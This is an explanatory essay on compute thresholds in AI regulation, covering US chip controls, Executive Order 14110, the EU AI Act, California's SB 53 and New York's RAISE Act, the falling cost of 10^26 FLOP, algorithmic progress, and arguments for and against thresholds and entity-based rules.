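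| Training compute of a model | 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in California | Crosses it sooner, as does running the same chips for longer |
| A developer's money | $500 million in yearly revenue in California | Crosses a limit on spending, but not one on revenue |

The American limits on AI chips have the same weakness as the MTOPS rule. As Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the controls include no means of preventing buyers from combining weaker chips. Under the October 2023 version, a chip's score was its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and chips scoring 4,800 or more required a licence. An H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's H20, designed for Chinese customers, scores about 2,400, so seven H20s together score slightly more than one H100.

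Such a limit can still make capacity more expensive. A Chinese buyer had to pay about three times as much for the same amount of computing with H20s as with H100s. A cluster with seven times as many chips also needs a larger network and has more parts that can fail.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required owners to report any computing cluster that could do 10^20 operations per second and had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 50,000 H100s reach that speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or 100,000 in 16-bit. The threshold applied to the cluster's total speed, so a buyer couldn't avoid it by using a larger number of slower chips. A serious AI developer couldn't easily avoid the network condition either, because a standard server with eight H100s already has 3,200 gigabits per second of network bandwidth. But the order counted each data centre separately, so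 two sites with 40,000 H100s each would both have been exempt.

The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster just large enough to require reporting would take about 12 days to do that many operations at its peak speed, or a month at 40 per cent utilisation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

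### Rules in force

The European Union's AI Act uses the lowest of the main thresholds for general-purpose models. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold as posing systemic risk for other reasons, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

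California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

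The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's, with the same 10^26 threshold and a revenue test of $500 million. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) still listed the European threshold as 10^25 and found that neither it nor the revoked US order imposed any duty based on the compute a model uses after training. Britain relies on voluntary agreements. China has no compute threshold in force, but an early draft of a Chinese AI law used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI".

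### The falling price of 10^26 FLOP

An H100 that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million hours

to do 10^26 FLOP. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million in rent. The European threshold costs a tenth as much, and the revoked order's threshold for biological models would cost about $140,000.

If rental prices fall in line with the recent 49 per cent yearly growth in price-performance, 10^26 FLOP will cost about $14 million after 5.8 years. The threshold would then cover developers with a tenth of the budget needed today, without any change in the law. Rents could fall more slowly if chips remain scarce.

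A limit on spending has the opposite problem. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP today, but after 5.8 years it would buy ten times as much. A developer could then train a much larger model without reaching the limit. New York's original version covered a model only if it exceeded both the computing and spending limits. At first, $100 million would have bought less than 10^26 FLOP, so the computing limit would have decided which models the law covered. After about ten months of falling prices, 10^26 FLOP would have cost less than $100 million, and the spending limit would have decided instead.

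The technology to cross 10^26 also existed before anyone did so. A three-month training run of that size needs about 32,000 H100s. At the beginning of 2023, the average dollar bought about 40 per cent as much computing as at the end of 2025, so the run might have cost around $350 million then. Several companies could have afforded that, though 32,000 H100s would have been about 25 per cent of all the AI computing power sold in the first quarter of 2023. The first known crossing came two years later, after developers had become willing to spend more and chipmakers had increased production.

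### How many models cross the threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies that first model as xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In May 2025 the institute projected how many would follow. It first estimated the size of the largest training run each year from the money available, the price-performance of chips and the length of the run. It then assumed that the sizes of other training runs, relative to the largest, would be distributed much as they had been since 2010.

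| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes that the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year until 2030, which now looks optimistic because budgets will probably grow more slowly before then. But the number of models above 10^26 doesn't depend very strongly on the largest budget. Once the biggest runs are far above the threshold, most models that cross it are ordinary ones, so the number depends more on how many developers train them and how their sizes vary. Even if investment in the largest cluster stops growing at $30 billion, about 60 models cross the threshold by 2030.

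A higher threshold only postpones the problem. In the median scenario, more than 100 models exceed 10^27 FLOP by 2030, and the first exceeds 10^28 in 2028. If the largest training run grows 4.6 times a year, a threshold set at the size of the largest run will be about a tenth of the size of the largest run 18 months later.

These figures aren't a forecast of regulators' workload. Epoch AI includes only notable models, such as those with record scores or many users, and it counts a model and its later variants as one. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it as one model, but a regulator might treat them separately. But one company may train many of the models, and a regulator could examine its safety practices once for all of them.

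### Better training methods

If better methods double algorithmic efficiency, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can match the performance of an older one trained with 10^26 FLOP while staying below the American thresholds.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which means efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to the range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year that Epoch AI reports. The interval is wide because published models differ in size, data and method all at once, so researchers need a statistical model to separate the effects.

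Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements on small models. Those improvements and others from the literature accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5 times a year. Ho and colleagues' estimates implied a gain of about 22,000-fold, or 2.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because it saves a larger share of the compute in larger models. If they are right, a regulator can't use a growth rate from the largest models to adjust a threshold for much smaller ones.

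The rate for converting one year's FLOP into another's also depends on the task. A method that helps a model predict text may help less with programming, and a developer can improve a model's programming a great deal with a small amount of well-chosen data. No single rate therefore works for every dangerous ability.

### Compute spent after pre-training

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, called pre-training, and then improve it in other ways. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), cites estimates that these later improvements can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

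Heim and Koessler nevertheless wanted regulators to count only pre-training. Later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and no more than 14 per cent in any case they knew of. Other companies might also fine-tune the same model many times, and if that counted, someone would have to keep recalculating the total.

This argument has become weaker because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of a measure that can go wrong, since reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have both become more important. The EU and California count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, but an operation used for practising mathematics problems may not improve a model by the same amount,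 or in the same ways, as one used for learning from text.

Distillation makes the total harder to interpret. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to write training material for a smaller one, the student. Suppose a student with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with 2 trillion parameters wrote one trillion of those tokens, at two FLOP per parameter per token, it used another 4 × 10^24. The EU's rules count the production of synthetic data, which raises the student's total from 6 × 10^24 to 10^25, right at the threshold. Neither total includes the far larger compute used to train the teacher. New York's original version dealt with this by covering students of frontier models if their own computing cost more than $5 million.

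### Compute spent when the model runs

A developer can also train a smaller model and have it generate longer reasoning, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might in this way match one trained with 10^26.

Whether this is a practical way around a threshold depends on how much people use the model. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP trains a model with about 910 billion parameters and 10^24 FLOP trains one with 91 billion. The small model therefore needs a tenth as much computing for each token. Suppose that it has to write a million tokens to match a 1,000-token answer from the large one. (This ratio is invented.) The costs per answer are

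large model: 2 × 9.1 × 10^11 × 1,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP

small model: 2 × 9.1 × 10^10 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP

The small model saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses 100 times as much compute per answer as the large model. The extra compute uses up the saving after about 550 million answers. A company with a popular chatbot would soon reach that number, so it would do better to train the large model. A group that wanted a million answers to help it break into computer networks would save nearly all of the large model's training compute. A training threshold therefore works better for models with many users than for models with a few very demanding uses.

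Adding more chips after training has a similar effect. A company with 100 times as many chips can run 100 times as many copies of the same model, or use much more computing on each problem, without changing the model's training compute.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of what a model can do and an even cruder measure of risk. They defend it as a way to decide which models regulators should look at first. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities or count its users. Compute also tends to rise with ability, takes little effort to calculate, and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small developers.

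Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that regulators can remove them if the model turns out to be harmless. They think the EU's law and Biden's order mostly followed this approach.

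The argument is strongest for models trained with far more compute than any before. Nobody has tested anything similar, so an early warning is valuable even if the model turns out to be safe. The argument is weaker for a model a tenth the size of the largest, because regulators may already know a lot about models of that size.

A developer's use of compute is easier to check in principle than in practice. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 48 megawatts, so the data centre would be hard to hide, and a cloud company knows how many chip-hours it has sold. But a developer could use different companies for different stages of training, and none of them would see the total. Ansari found that the EU, the United States under Biden's order, and Britain had all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them.

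### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for a fixed threshold to be useful. Better data, better methods and more compute when the model is used can all make a small model more capable than a large one.

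One of her examples compares two models with published weights. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B, released a year later, has 8 billion but did better on standard tests. Based on parameter counts and training tokens, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23, or about a fifth as much.

This example shows that compute is a poor way to rank models from different years and developers. It is weaker evidence against a threshold at the frontier, because both models were far below 10^25 FLOP. A threshold can be useful even if compute ranks models badly, as long as it catches most of the models that matter. Hooker's objection is stronger once a small model can do something dangerous, because the threshold would miss it.

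Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper raised relevant problems but misrepresented the existing rules and the role that thresholds play in them. Their reply answers the complaint that compute can't determine how dangerous a model is, since they don't propose using it for that. It doesn't address models below the threshold. For those, they propose relying partly on other laws, such as rules for AI in particular fields, which works only if those laws exist and cover the danger.

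Developers could also use the techniques that Hooker described to stay below a threshold on purpose. Heim and Koessler distinguish gradual improvements in efficiency from deliberate evasion. The distinction matters little to a regulator if either one produces a dangerous model that no one has to report. But a leading company that limits itself to 10^26 FLOP gives up whatever the same techniques would have achieved with more compute.

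### Which way to move the number

Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time, and many supporters of thresholds agree. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure itself as well as the number. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly.

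It is harder to decide which direction to move the threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower it, since a model with a given ability needs less compute each year. But as prices fall, a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers, which is a reason to raise it. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and shows where the threshold would be after five years under four different aims. It assumes that each year methods improve by a factor of 2.8, price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.6.

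| What the threshold should keep constant | Threshold after five years, FLOP | Rental cost at that time |
|---|---|---|
| The number of operations | 10^26 | $19 million |
| The ability of the models it covers | 6 × 10^23 | $110,000 |
| The cost of reaching it | 7 × 10^26 | $140 million |
| The distance from the largest runs | 2 × 10^29 | $39 billion |

A threshold that tracks ability would soon cover universities and small companies. Because estimates for better methods range from 1.8 to 5.3, the threshold could end up anywhere from 2 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so regulators wouldn't know where to set it. A threshold that tracks the largest runs would cover only a few companies, but each year it would exempt models more capable than those it had covered before.

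Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the kind of danger. If an ability is dangerous whoever has it, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall until people have found a defence. If the main worry is unknown abilities in the most advanced models, it should rise as those models use more compute. Heim and Koessler add that evidence that models are safer than regulators feared would justify a higher threshold, and that it may also need to change if the number of attackers or society's ability to withstand them changes.

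### Regulating the developer

Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by applying rules to companies instead of models. Brundage and colleagues note that regulators often use compute, revenue or spending because these are easier to administer than measures of ability. They propose independent audits of AI companies, and define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. This standard rises as the technology improves, as export limits would have under the old proposal to base them on the TOP500.

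In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for rules that depend on the developer, and suggested selecting companies by a measure such as their total spending on AI research. The rules could then apply to a company's security, its experiments and the models it uses internally, and the company couldn't escape them by keeping one training run just below a threshold. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue for auditing whole organisations, since a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

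A spending test also works well when a developer buys more of the same chips. Ten times as many chips cost about ten times as much, whether they are fast or slow and whether the developer uses them for pre-training, reinforcement learning or running agents. The developer therefore can't avoid the test by moving compute from one stage to another. It could still divide its spending among affiliated companies, so lawmakers have to count those companies together.

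Revenue is easier to verify than spending, but a revenue threshold can miss important developers. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a model with 10^27 FLOP before it had any customers. Under California's law, it would have to publish information about its models and report incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, as it would if the threshold were based on spending on computing.

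Neither test would cover a small company that distils a dangerous model for $2 million, or a group that downloads one and runs it on rented chips. California combines the compute and revenue tests, so the heaviest duties fall on large companies that train large models. Lawmakers who also want to cover cheap but dangerous models need tests based on what a model can do.
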